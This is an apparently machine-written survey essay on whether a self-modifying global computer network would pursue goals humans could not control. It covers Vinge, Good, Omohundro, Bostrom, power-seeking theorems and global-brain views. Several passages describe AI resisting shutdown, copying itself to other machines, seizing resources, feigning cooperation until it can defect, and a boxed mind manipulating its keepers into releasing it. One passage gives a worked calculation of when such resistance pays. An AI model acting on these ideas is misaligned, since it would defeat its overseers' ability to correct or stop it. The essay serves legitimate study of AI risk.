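# Whether a self-improving global computing system would have goals that humans could not control

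## What it would mean for a computer network to wake up

A computer network is a collection of machines that exchange data, most of them with separate owners and jobs. Since at least the early 1960s, a few mathematicians and computer scientists have asked whether such a collection could come to act as a single system with its own goals. A network that could also redesign itself raises the questions of what those goals would become and whether people could influence them.

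The security technologist Bruce Schneier argues in *The Internet of Things Will Be the World's Biggest Robot* (Schneier on Security, 2016) that people are building a "world-sized robot" without noticing. He describes sensors as the internet's eyes and ears, actuators (the motors, locks and valves that computers operate) as its hands and feet, and the servers in between as its brain. The robot is a metaphor, and a traffic camera and a hospital's drug pump may share a data centre without serving a common purpose. Waking up would mean that the parts began to act as one goal-directed system.

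### Vinge's essay

The idea of a computer network waking up appears in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He added that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four ways it could happen. Researchers might build a computer that was "awake" and superhuman. Large computer networks, together with "their associated users", might wake up as a single superhuman entity. The link between people and computers might become so close that the users themselves counted as superhuman. Biologists might also find ways to improve the human brain.

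The second route includes users because Vinge was thinking of people and machines becoming capable together, more than of a machine that shuts people out. He thought this would be easier than building a mind from nothing, since evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans. Of all the projects he listed, he thought the use of the internet as a combined human and machine tool was moving fastest and might succeed first. His evidence was modest. He believed that the computer systems of the day would have broken down under their own complexity without the "group mind" of Usenet, an early system of discussion groups in which administrators helped one another. This is a reason to think that connected people solve problems well, but not that the network connecting them has goals.

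Vinge later divided the network route in two. As Gizmodo summarised his 2008 list of scenarios, humanity and its networks, computers and databases together become a superhuman being in the "Internet Scenario", while in "Digital Gaia" the network of embedded microprocessors (the chips in devices such as lifts and thermostats) becomes one by itself. The difference matters for control because only the first network includes people who can object to what it is doing. In a debate on the Extropians mailing list with Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Vinge had already said that any bet was foolish but that he thought a very sudden takeoff from finely distributed systems was most likely. His second most likely outcome was that nothing happens, because programmers never learn to manage the complexity of their own software.

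The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed physically confining superhuman machines, or binding them with rules, so that people could use their results safely. Vinge thought neither would work. To argue against confinement, he asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house, with limited data access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly. One minute for the masters is then nearly two years for the prisoner, who has ample time to think up "helpful advice" that happens to lead to release. The story is persuasive, but it assumes that the masters act on the advice and that the prisoner wants to get out. A person would want to get out, but whether a network would is the question in dispute.

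Vinge's argument against built-in rules, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, applies whatever goals the machine has. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would also make a machine clearly less able than its unrestricted rivals, and that human competition would then favour the more dangerous models. The argument therefore depends on the choices of buyers and armies as well as on the machines. It would fail if safety rules turned out to reduce a machine's abilities only slightly, or if governments could enforce the same rules on everyone. Vinge was sure governments could not, and he thought a law against an advance in automation merely guarantees that somebody else gets it first.

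That left the hope that a superior mind might be kind. Vinge recalled a "Meta-Golden Rule" from the statistician I. J. Good, which he paraphrased as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He could not find where Good had written it, and he admitted that most of his friends did not believe in it, because it is hard to say what the stronger party gains. Still, if humans could live by such a rule, that would be some evidence that such kindness is possible. Vinge thought people also had one kind of influence, which was to set the initial conditions, much as a small disturbance sets off an avalanche. He conceded that nobody may know which initial conditions are the right ones.

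### The intelligence explosion

Vinge's forecast rests on an older argument, also Good's. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, considered a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided, in the passage that Vinge quotes, that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." Good thought humanity's survival depended on building it early, and he wrongly expected it before 2000. His argument does not settle how fast the explosion would happen. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky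 later treated the process as a kind of reinvestment, in which gains in thinking are used to produce further gains, at a speed that depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find. AI laboratories now use their own systems in this way for part of their research. The worry about what the machines would aim at is as old as Good's argument. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas (Muehlhauser, 2012), reports that Alan Turing was already predicting in 1951 that machines would take control, and that Good had written of the need for human-friendly goals by 1959.

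### By accident or by engineering

Good's intelligence explosion starts from a machine that somebody built. On another account, a network wakes by accident, and a mind appears once enough computers are connected and given enough data. Vinge's essay comes close to this account in places. He expected the event to surprise even the researchers involved, and wrote that if networking spread into embedded systems everywhere, it might seem as if "our artifacts as a whole had suddenly wakened."

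Few people who work out the details are convinced that a network would wake up just by growing. The simplest objection is that nobody explains how it would happen. In Weird Things' *looking for a ghost in the machine* (2009), a sceptical blogger reports asking how a machine would spontaneously become self-aware. Many replies described how far technology had come, but none gave specifics. Natural selection shaped the brain's wiring over a very long time, so brains are no precedent for a mind that arises from size alone. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, called a baby a product of billions of years of evolution, and thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. After that, reaching a baby's intelligence would be mostly a matter of expense. On this view, size helps only once the structure is right, and nobody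 has selected or trained the internet as a whole to do anything.

Size may even make a network less unified. In a note to the same essay, Good wondered whether a brain with more than a certain number of neurons would have insuperable problems of organisation, just as companies and countries can be too large. He did not press the point, and offered other explanations for the facts that seemed to support it. In another note, however, he reported a warning from R. A. Fairthorne that experiments on small artificial neural networks could mislead, since a system may behave differently once it has enough components. So nobody can rule out a threshold. But the internet has grown enormously since 1993 without any sign of a common purpose, and anyone who believes that a large enough network would wake up now has to explain why the threshold is higher still.

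On the second account, a network would wake up mostly through the work of engineers. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom treats networks and organisations as one of several paths to an intellect far beyond that of humans. *SRG 4*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, lists what makes such a network more capable: better communication channels, incentives that align its members, less bureaucratic failure, and mechanisms for pooling what the members know. These improvements all come gradually, through technical and institutional work, and the internet is a candidate for such a network.

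Bostrom then asks whether the internet could become more than the backbone of a loose collective. In a passage quoted on organism.earth, he imagines it as "a virtual skull housing an emerging unified super-intellect." After years of engineering, the web might have the computing power and every other resource needed for explosive growth except one ingredient. When someone supplied that ingredient, the system could "blaze up with superintelligence." Bostrom calls this "at least conceivable", a much weaker claim than a forecast.

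The engineered version can be just as sudden as the accidental one, and the person who adds the last component may have no idea what it will do. But people can influence the engineered version far more, because they design, test and decide to connect each component. Even if nobody chose the result, any goals the unified system has will come at least partly from people's choices.

### Agents, goals and control

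*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* gives a common definition of an intelligent agent as a system that perceives and acts in some environment. This definition is too broad for the question of control, because a doorbell with a camera nearly meets it. In the narrower sense used here, an agent is a system whose behaviour one can predict well by assuming that it chooses its actions to bring about certain outcomes. A chess program is an agent within its game, because someone who knows nothing about its code can still predict much of its play by asking which moves would help it win.

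A goal is an outcome that a system reliably steers towards, adjusting its actions when circumstances change. We can test whether a system has a goal by seeing how it responds to an obstacle. A driver who finds the road home closed takes another road, because her goal is to get home. If a wind-up car meets a wall, it keeps pushing, which shows that it had no goal even though it was moving in some direction.

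Alignment is agreement between the goals a system pursues and the goals people intend it to have. Human institutions can lack it too. If a call centre pays its staff by the number of calls they close, calls will be short and customers' problems may stay unsolved. The staff are competent, but they are pursuing what the pay scheme rewards, which differs from what the manager intended.

Control, as distinct from alignment, is people's ability to correct, redirect or stop a system, whatever its goals. A driving instructor has control through a second brake pedal, which works whether the pupil is careful or reckless. An excellent driver in a car without that pedal is aligned with the instructor but outside the instructor's control. Alignment and control can partly substitute for each other, but if a pupil could disconnect the pedal unnoticed, the instructor would have only the pupil's goodwill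 to rely on.

Self-modification therefore makes the problem harder. A system modifies itself when it changes its own code, memory, structure or weights (the numbers that a neural network learns in training and that determine its output), or the design of its successor. A phone would modify itself in this sense if it wrote its own update, but not if it installed the manufacturer's. A club that can amend its constitution is a closer comparison, because it can also change the rule about who may make amendments. In 1962, Good noted that a selfish machine might not want to design a better machine to replace it, so he suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. He did not ask whether the improved machine would still have the same aims.

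Talk of waking also suggests consciousness, and much of the literature does not distinguish being conscious from acting as one agent. Good considered the objection that machines cannot have motives because they feel neither pleasure nor pain. He replied that homing missiles "behave as if they were motivated," and added that machines might feel pleasure and pain after all. The pilot of the aircraft ahead needs to know what the missile is steering towards and whether anything can turn it aside, not whether it has an inner life. A network could likewise act as one agent without any experience, and it is at least imaginable that a network could have experiences without any joint aim. Whether people could control such a network depends only on what it does, though consciousness would matter a great deal to how they ought to treat it.

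Good expected machines to communicate so closely that they could act as a single machine, which would give them an advantage over human committees, which rely on slow speech. If the links were tight enough, he wrote, whether there was one machine or several would be "a matter of definition". This seems partly right, but the definition affects how many systems people would have to bargain with or correct. They would have one if a single set of goals predicted the behaviour of the whole better than separate goals predicted the behaviour of the parts, and many otherwise.

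### Three questions and five answers

The question of what goals a self-modifying network would have divides into three: whether it would have goals at all, whether they would match human goals, and whether people could change them or stop the network if they did not match. The third question matters even if the network has no goals, because a system without goals can still do harm and be hard to switch off. Good hardly separated these questions. He wanted a single machine under the control of the United Nations and assumed that the control would hold.

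Writers on the subject have given five broad answers:

- The network would pursue ends of its own and resist control, since almost any end is easier to reach for a system that keeps running and keeps its resources.
- It would share human values, because people and their records would be part of it, as in the idea of a global brain or in the researcher Ben Goertzel's proposal that a "global Web mind" will eventually draw in most of humanity.
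- It would have no unified goals, only many parts with purposes that conflict or fail to add up.
- It would drift, through many small changes and the pressure of competition, towards goals that nobody chose.
- People could shape its goals by design, through the rules, incentives and oversight that govern its parts, even if general intelligence first appeared as a "patchwork" of specialised agents.

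## The view that it would pursue its own ends and resist control

The case for expecting a self-modifying network to resist control is that almost any goal would give it reason to do so, even if it were not malicious. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008), against the common assumption that a system with harmless goals will be harmless.

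In a conference talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), Omohundro used the example of a robot that only plays chess. It can't play while it is off, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. It also has a reason to break into other machines, copy itself there and take resources that would help it play. Omohundro compared the result to a human sociopath obsessed with chess. He called such tendencies "drives", meaning that they appear without being programmed unless designers explicitly counteract them. He was describing a default, and he ended the talk by asking for careful design.

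Self-modification is central to Omohundro's version. A better algorithm improves everything a system does later, so almost any system has a reason to look for one. If engineers deny it access to its own code, getting around that barrier becomes another problem to solve. If they give it an aversion to changing itself, it might build a separate agent to make the changes. Omohundro thought it hopeless to prevent self-improvement and wanted designers to concentrate on the goals. Eight years later, in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016), he was still puzzled that clever people disputed a point his nine-year-old nephew could explain to his friends.

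In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) kept the idea but disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People file tax returns to save themselves trouble, for example, without needing an urge to do so.

### Three premises

Bostrom divided the argument into two theses about possible minds. A conclusion about the systems people will actually build also requires a premise about how hard it is to give a machine the intended goal.

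The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit on its final goals, the ones it pursues for their own sake. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Such skill can serve almost any goal, just as a good route planner works for any destination, so a very capable machine could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on a beach. He allowed a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and a machine that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

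Some philosophers believe that there are moral facts and that anyone who fully understands them will be moved to act on them. If so, a sufficiently intelligent network might become good by thinking. Bostrom replied that a machine could be excellent at planning and still lack whatever faculty grasps moral facts. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both in theory and as physical machines. If no version of the thesis were true, people could rely on a network's intelligence to correct its goals, which was the hope behind Good's Meta-Golden Rule. But the thesis is only about which minds are possible, so it gives no reason to think that a network built by people would have strange goals.

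Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means. Bostrom lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Modest goals may not avoid the problem. A machine told to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep using resources to recheck the count, as long as this didn't sacrifice anything it cared about. If the claim were false, a network with an odd goal would be mostly harmless. It might calculate the digits of pi on the computers it had and leave everyone else alone.

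The premise about training links these possible minds to real ones. If engineers could reliably produce the goal they intended, they could choose one that left people in control. Training commonly fails in two ways. First, engineers may reward the wrong thing. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent that learned to put a bucket over its head because researchers rewarded it for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes. Second, engineers may reward the right thing but produce a goal that matches it only during training. One agent learned to open chests with keys, but when keys became plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

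Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue for this view most forcefully in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that engineers grow modern AI systems more than they design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the output is good, but nobody chooses the resulting preferences or can read them from the numbers. They compare this to evolution, which shaped people to find energy-rich food but produced creatures that enjoy sweeteners with no energy in them. They conclude that a superhuman system built by anything like present methods would kill everyone. Bostrom was far more guarded, noting only that a machine with a simple, alien goal is probably easier to build than one with human values.

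### A worked example

Suppose an agent values finishing a task at 100 and not finishing it at 0. There is a 20% chance that someone will shut it down first, and it can remove that chance at a loss of 5, perhaps by copying itself to another machine. Its expected value is 0.8 × 100 = 80 if it does nothing and 100 − 5 = 95 if it acts, so it acts. The result is the same whether the task is curing a disease or counting sand, because the task affects the calculation only through its value of 100. In general, an agent that values its goal at V, and can remove a probability p of shutdown at a loss of c, does better by removing it whenever pV is greater than c.

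The agent's other values still affect the calculation, even though its task does not. If the agent also counted defying its operators as a loss of 20, its total cost would be 25, so it could expect only 75 and would leave the switch alone. It would also gain nothing by resisting if another machine would finish the task just as well. An agent unsure whether it has the right goal may do better by letting people switch it off, which is the idea behind a model called the off-switch game. Much of the philosophical dispute is in effect about how large c would be.

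### The power-seeking theorems

An example with convenient numbers proves little about agents in general. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to prove a result that covers most goals. They use a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states and a finite set of actions that move an agent between them, sometimes with random results. A reward function R gives each state a number. A policy picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy earns the largest possible total reward, with later rewards reduced by a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. V*(s, γ) is that largest total when the agent starts from state s.

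Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to do well from there, across many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent did not choose, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, an agent that is permanently off has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

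The theorems avoid assuming that any particular rewards are likely. Take any reward function and shuffle its numbers among the states in every possible way. An action is optimal for "most" reward functions, in this sense, if at least as many shuffles favour it over the alternative as favour the alternative over it. If P(a) is the probability that action a is optimal, the main result for any discount rate is that

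P(a) ≥ P(a′) for most reward functions,

provided that the options open after a include a copy of those open after a′, and that the agent can reach either set of options only by taking the corresponding action. A copy means the same pattern of possible futures with the states relabelled in pairs. The proof works by matching. Whenever a reward function favours a′, swapping the paired states' rewards produces one that favours a, and no two reward functions share a partner. So a cannot lose the vote.

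The result about shutdown applies to agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. Being off is a state that the agent can never leave. If there are at least two other states in which it could remain for good, most ways of shuffling the rewards among states make it optimal to end up somewhere other than off. In a simple case with nine such states besides off, where all ten have different rewards, off has the highest reward in only one shuffle in ten. In the video game Pac-Man, where a player who stays alive can reach thousands of lasting configurations, not dying immediately is optimal for most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's real score.

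The assumptions are strong: the agent knows its state, its policy is optimal, and its world is finite and has the right symmetry. Turner and colleagues wrote that even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal, though they expected the main conclusions to generalise. Turner and Tadepalli partly generalised them in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which drops the requirement of optimality and covers any decision-maker that can be pointed at different outcomes by changing a parameter, such as its reward. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicts that, insofar as trained systems optimise the reward they were trained on, they will tend to seek power for most settings of that reward. This is a large condition, because researchers dispute whether trained systems do optimise their reward.

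Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal agents that care about the distant future would gather resources at others' expense, but they did not prove that such agents would harm people. They acknowledged that they had no formal account of when power-seeking disempowers anyone else.

Thorstad thinks the theorems fall too far short of the conjecture to support it. The formula defines power as the ability to achieve goals, and an agent could want that ability in order to save whales. An agent might also avoid shutdown without trying to rule anyone. Shutdown avoidance would explain why people could not stop a system that was already trying to disempower them, but it does not show that the system would try.

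His most inventive objection replaces the single off state with Dreamland, a large group of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave, such as counting different numbers of sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that the agent would go there under most reward functions, so one could make it safe by telling it about Dreamland. A defender will answer that a clever agent would see that counting sheep forever amounts to being off. That seems right, but it means that the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do. The defender then has to argue from what the agent wants in the outside world, as the informal argument did.

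Shuffling also treats every arrangement of values as equally relevant, although training makes some likelier than others. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers on paper does not show that he might easily have grown up with them swapped. Adding blackmail and murder to his options produces many more bad arrangements without making him any likelier to have one. Turner and colleagues had conceded in a footnote that some shuffles may be likelier than others in practice. The theorems are therefore best read as describing what to expect from an optimal agent if one knows nothing about how it got its goals, and people usually know something about that.

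### Valuing power and pursuing it

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues that even complete ignorance would not support Bostrom's whole list. *Instrumental Divergence* separates Bostrom's definition into two claims, that power would be valuable to have and that it would be rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow get what he wants, but he does not try to become one because the attempt would take too much time and might fail. A machine whose only goal was to fetch someone a quart of milk quickly would do worse if it stopped to improve its own mind first.

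To see what rationality alone implies, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random. Each possible way the world could be gets a score, drawn independently of the others and with the same average. In a one-off decision between any two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. In wider choices she has three biases, towards acts that leave less to chance, acts that keep her present desires, and acts that allow more choices later. For example, if five prizes are offered one per day and she may take only one, the first has a one-in-five chance of being the best, so she will probably wait.

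This is different from a bias towards survival. Suppose that each round of Russian roulette Sia survives earns her another choice, while the safe option ends the game. If she makes a plan and sticks to it, she will probably play, because most of the available plans begin with playing. Gallow also doubts that removing humans would give an agent more choices, since other agents tend to force more decisions on it. He concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains some truth but does not make catastrophe the default.

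One weakness of this argument is that it compares acts two at a time. Any two complete plans might be equally likely to beat each other even if most of the best plans start by gathering resources. In an online exchange about a draft, Gallow said that his account of rationality was standard, and invited critics who disliked his way of spreading probability over desires to propose a better one. That is a fair request, but nobody will draw a real network's goals at random, so a proof about whether random goals favour power cannot settle what the network would do.

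Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, answers Gallow and an earlier version of Thorstad's paper, and partly defends the thesis. On his simplest definition, an agent has more power in one situation than in another if it can bring about every probability distribution over outcomes that it could in the other, and some further ones. He proves that an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the situation that gives it more power. If the new possibilities extend the old ones in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent will almost certainly choose that situation, and will accept some loss or risk to reach it. Survival fits this pattern too, because a destroyed agent can bring about only one distribution.

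Gallow warned that, under some definitions, the claim that power is valuable is true but uninteresting. Tarsney's best answer is an agent's willingness to give up other things for power, because that is a prediction about behaviour.

His other result limits the prediction. Most real choices involve giving up one ability to gain another, and in those cases no general measure of power predicts what an agent with unknown goals will prefer. For example, an agent might face four possible outcomes. In one situation, it can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise any one to a probability of 1/2, leaving the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that finds only one outcome bad will prefer the first situation, because it can be certain of a good outcome instead of having a 5/6 chance. An agent that finds only one outcome good will prefer the second, because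 its chance of getting that outcome is 1/2 instead of 1/3. Deciding which situation gives "more power" therefore requires knowing something about the agent's goals.

The difficulty mostly disappears for absolute power, which would let an agent bring about any outcome it liked and so serve its goals as well as possible, whatever they were. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence is most informative about agents with a good chance of almost total control, and much less informative about agents with many rivals, for whom seeking power is risky and closes off other options.

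### How much power, and at what price

Even an agent that pursues power may not pursue enough of it to threaten anyone. Thorstad points out that most people want money, few would rob a bank for it, and very few want to rule the world. The argument from power-seeking assumes that agents would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity to achieve their goals, a much stronger claim than saying that power is useful. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states. A state can seek power without trying to destroy every competitor, perhaps because it gives some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

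These comparisons are persuasive about people and states, but they depend on human scruples. In terms of the worked example, someone who would never rob a bank has a very large c. A network might also have a large c, but only if its training gave it one. Bostrom worried about a network that cooperated only because it benefited from cooperating. Such a network could behave well for years, then stop as soon as it expected to do better without people.

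Thorstad does give a reason to expect scruples. The older examples of misplaced goals come from simple systems that maximised a reward exactly as it was specified, whereas language models understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, which he described as far from the best model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave the right moral reasons. This weakens the case that a machine would cause a disaster by misunderstanding an instruction. It is much weaker evidence about what a model would do with real power, because a model could know the right answer and still have other aims, as the orthogonality thesis holds. The argument's defenders expect a highly capable system to know exactly what people wanted.

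### Amodei's objection

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, raised a more empirical doubt in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argued that the pessimistic case assumes a machine single-mindedly pursuing one narrow, coherent goal. The models that researchers study look different, because they pick up many human-like motives and characters from the text they learn from. Amodei thought that studying these models closely was a better guide than reasoning from first principles. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings.

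If he is right, Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong to treat alien goals as the near-certain result of training. But an agent need not be single-minded to have a reason to resist shutdown. An agent with ten projects worth 10 each loses the same 100 at shutdown as an agent with one project worth 100. Mixed motives make an agent safer only if some of them weigh against resisting, as honesty or respect for its operators would. So the objection succeeds to the extent that a model's character includes such motives and they hold when the stakes are high. Inconsistent behaviour raises a separate doubt about whether a model has stable goals at all.

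Later systems may also not resemble present ones. A fictional forecast called AI 2027 comes up in the discussion of *On the Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the essay on the forum LessWrong. In the forecast, one generation of models is mostly aligned, the next is misaligned but not hostile, and the one after that works against its makers. If progress went that way, reassuring evidence from the early models would be accurate but misleading about later ones. The scenario is invented and shows only that this is possible, but given that possibility, the objection holds only if there is reason to think that the mixed character of current models will last.

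Omohundro argued that a system able to inspect and modify its own design would want to repair inconsistencies in its preferences until it acted on one consistent set. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, for example, will waste fuel driving in circles. Bostrom was less sure. Repairs take time and effort, and an agent that nobody is exploiting may have little reason to remove every inconsistency. An agent could also remove its contradictions and keep its scruples, since a consistent agent can care about many things.

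Amodei still thought that some of the unpredictable behaviours of complicated models could prove coherent, persistent and destructive. A model might seek power because it had taken on a character who does, without working out that power is useful. He therefore considered the danger possible, while Yudkowsky and Soares considered it almost certain, so they disagreed mainly about how likely it is.

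### What a network adds

A network changes the numbers in the worked example, starting with those for resources. A single robot has to get hold of other machines before it can use them, while a network already runs on many computers and is connected to many more. Bostrom argued that an agent is more likely to benefit from gathering resources when they are easier to obtain, even if its real interests are small and local.

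The second change is that people have no single place to intervene. Software can copy itself, and Bostrom suggested that agents able to swap memories and skills might work more like a "functional soup" than a society of separate individuals. Only the goal would then need to survive, not any particular copy of the software. A copy might not resist being switched off, because others would carry on its work. An operator who tested one machine and found it cooperative would therefore have learned little about the network.

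Spreading out also reduces the reason to resist. If people have only a 1% chance of stopping the whole network, an agent that values its task at 100 gains only 1 by removing that chance, so it will not give up 5 to do so. Such a network might never fight anyone, but people would still have lost control of it, with no act of defiance to warn them.

A network's size also weakens the argument in one respect. The internet has many owners and already runs competing AI systems, so a newly unified part of it would probably face rivals. Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to predict least in that situation, and Bostrom admitted that strategic considerations then complicate his conclusions in ways nobody fully understands. The argument is strongest for a network that has absorbed or outgrown its rivals, since near-absolute power would then be within its reach.

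## The view that it would share human values

Writers on the global brain argue that the planet's people and computers form one information-processing system, and that a network with people among its working parts has no interests apart from theirs. They therefore reject the assumption, made in the case for resistance, that people and the network are two parties and one can get in the other's way. Two other arguments for shared values don't require people to be parts of the network. One relies on the human writing from which AI systems learn, and the other on the hope that a good enough reasoner would discover moral truths and act on them. People often treat these three arguments as one, but each could fail even if the others were sound.

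### People as working parts

The systems theorist Francis Heylighen (2002), in *The Global Brain as a New Utopia*, explains how a web of documents could learn as a brain does. When two neurons fire in close succession, the connection between them grows stronger. Heylighen and his colleague Johan Bollen applied the same rule to web pages. If a reader opens one page soon after another, software strengthens the link between them, or creates one if none exists. Each page shows only the links above a minimum weight, so links that readers rarely use eventually disappear. If people reading about asthma often reach a page about damp houses by way of other pages, the software will add a direct link without an editor having to decide that the subjects are related.

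The web "thinks", in Heylighen's sense, when a software agent searches it for someone. The agent learns what its user likes from what the user reads. It then activates the pages that match those interests and passes the activation along the links in proportion to their weights, so it can find useful pages the user would not have known to ask for.

Human preferences enter this system mostly through behaviour. Heylighen's main example is city transport, where each traveller's agent bargains for a route based on how its owner weighs time against money, while vans go wherever passengers are waiting. This bargaining ignores harm to bystanders, so he lets governments add their own weights, such as a ban on noisy buses near a hospital or a charge that rises with the pollution that sensors record.

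But what people do can differ from what they would want on reflection. A smoker who would rather quit, for example, still strengthens the links to cigarette sellers by using them. Somebody also has to choose what the software rewards. Heylighen assumed that people's profiles would stay on their own computers and that the network would need only anonymous totals. The large web companies instead keep detailed profiles on their own servers and set the ranking rules themselves, so their preferences also influence the system.

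Heylighen thought that fears of losing control were misplaced, because the global brain "is controlled by all the people that are part of it" and would stop existing if they stopped using it. This is true in the same way that money would become worthless if everyone refused it. But anyone who refused money alone would go hungry, and the more useful a network becomes, the harder it is for any one person to leave. Heylighen opens his own essay by observing that society has become less predictable and controllable as change has accelerated. A system can respond to millions of people even if none of them, and no group they could realistically form, can correct it.

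### Goertzel's two phases

Goertzel's mid-1990s essay on the global Web mind supports the composition argument only in part, although he is often grouped with Heylighen. In his design, called WebMind, every web page becomes an active program that looks for related pages. Activation spreads along the links, and the most active pages get extra freedom to rearrange their links. The software adds its own links and keeps the ones people made. The design has no central controller, and Goertzel thought nobody could impose intelligence on the web from above.

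In what he calls Phase One, the resulting mind is separate from people, who interact with it through their screens. Most people merge with it only in Phase Two, and he describes the intelligence they would join as "alien". The composition argument therefore offers no reassurance about Phase One, when people would first need to know the network's goals.

Goertzel was confident for a different reason. He regarded the sanity of the Web mind, by which he meant harmony among its parts, as an engineering problem that people could fix as they went along. His main worry was that the most profitable Web mind might not be the sanest. Harmony among the parts also does not guarantee kindness to outsiders, since the members of an army can work well together and still harm other people. Goertzel was still optimistic a decade later, when Brooks (2009) reported in *Unknown internet 2* that he thought humanity's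 outlook was probably better with a coherent and purposeful internet mind than without one. Heylighen agreed, and expected that people would hardly notice the difference at first.

### A society of people and agents

A recent version of the composition argument is about AI agents instead of web pages. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that the idea of a single mind improving itself to godlike intelligence is almost certainly wrong. They attribute earlier leaps in intelligence to new forms of social organisation, such as language, writing, law and bureaucracy. They expect the next leap to come from people and AI agents working in shifting combinations, with one person directing many agents or one agent serving many people.

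Part of their evidence comes from the reasoning of individual models. When researchers rewarded language models only for correct answers, the models' written reasoning began to resemble a debate, with different voices questioning and checking one another. Strengthening this conversational pattern made the answers more accurate. The finding supports the claim that good reasoning has a social form, but it is not evidence about whether actual people will take part or what the reasoning will be for.

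Evans and colleagues don't claim that the values of such a society would match human ones. They want courts, markets and audits for agents, with AI systems in one branch of government checking those in another, because they think no concentration of intelligence should regulate itself. They would have little reason to want these checks if including people in the system were enough. One of their own examples also raises a problem for the composition argument. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts did not understand their effect on the economy, and the system as a whole was more intelligent than he was. The fact that he was part of the system doesn't mean that it served his interests.

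Evans and colleagues foresee eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions of agents, and eventually trillions. With one trillion agents, there would be 125 for every person. If influence on the network depends on how much of its activity each participant contributes, people would have little influence.

### Cells and bodies

A system may not serve the interests of its parts, even when it depends on them. A body depends entirely on its cells, yet it constantly sheds skin cells, and a human embryo's fingers separate because the cells between them die. A body needs healthy cells, but it can lose almost any one of them. Heylighen can't easily dismiss the comparison, since he likens the arrival of the global brain to the evolution of many-celled organisms from single cells.

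Global brain researchers argued about this on their own mailing lists, and Goertzel's essay reproduces some of the messages. The physicist Gottfried Mayer-Kress expected people to support the larger system once they saw that doing so made them better off, much as they pay taxes. He added that the system would need communication close enough to detect and suppress violations. Paulo Garrido argued instead that if society ever became an organism with a brain, people should probably kill it, because an organism has to limit the freedom of its components and in this case "the components are us". Goertzel found this somewhat paranoid but well thought out. He conceded that the global brain would be good in some respects and bad in others, and said he believed most firmly that nobody would be able to resist it. The philosopher Susan Schneider has since described the global brain in darker terms.

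Heylighen's reply is that a global brain gets its intelligence from the variety and independence of its members, so if they all made the same choices it would be no cleverer than one person. A network that needed independent people would have a reason to keep them independent. In this it differs from a body, whose cells mostly share the same genes. But the need for independence protects people only while they contribute something that machines can't supply more efficiently, and a network able to redesign itself could replace its human parts one at a time. The composition argument therefore weakens as the network comes to depend less on people.

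### Values learned from human writing

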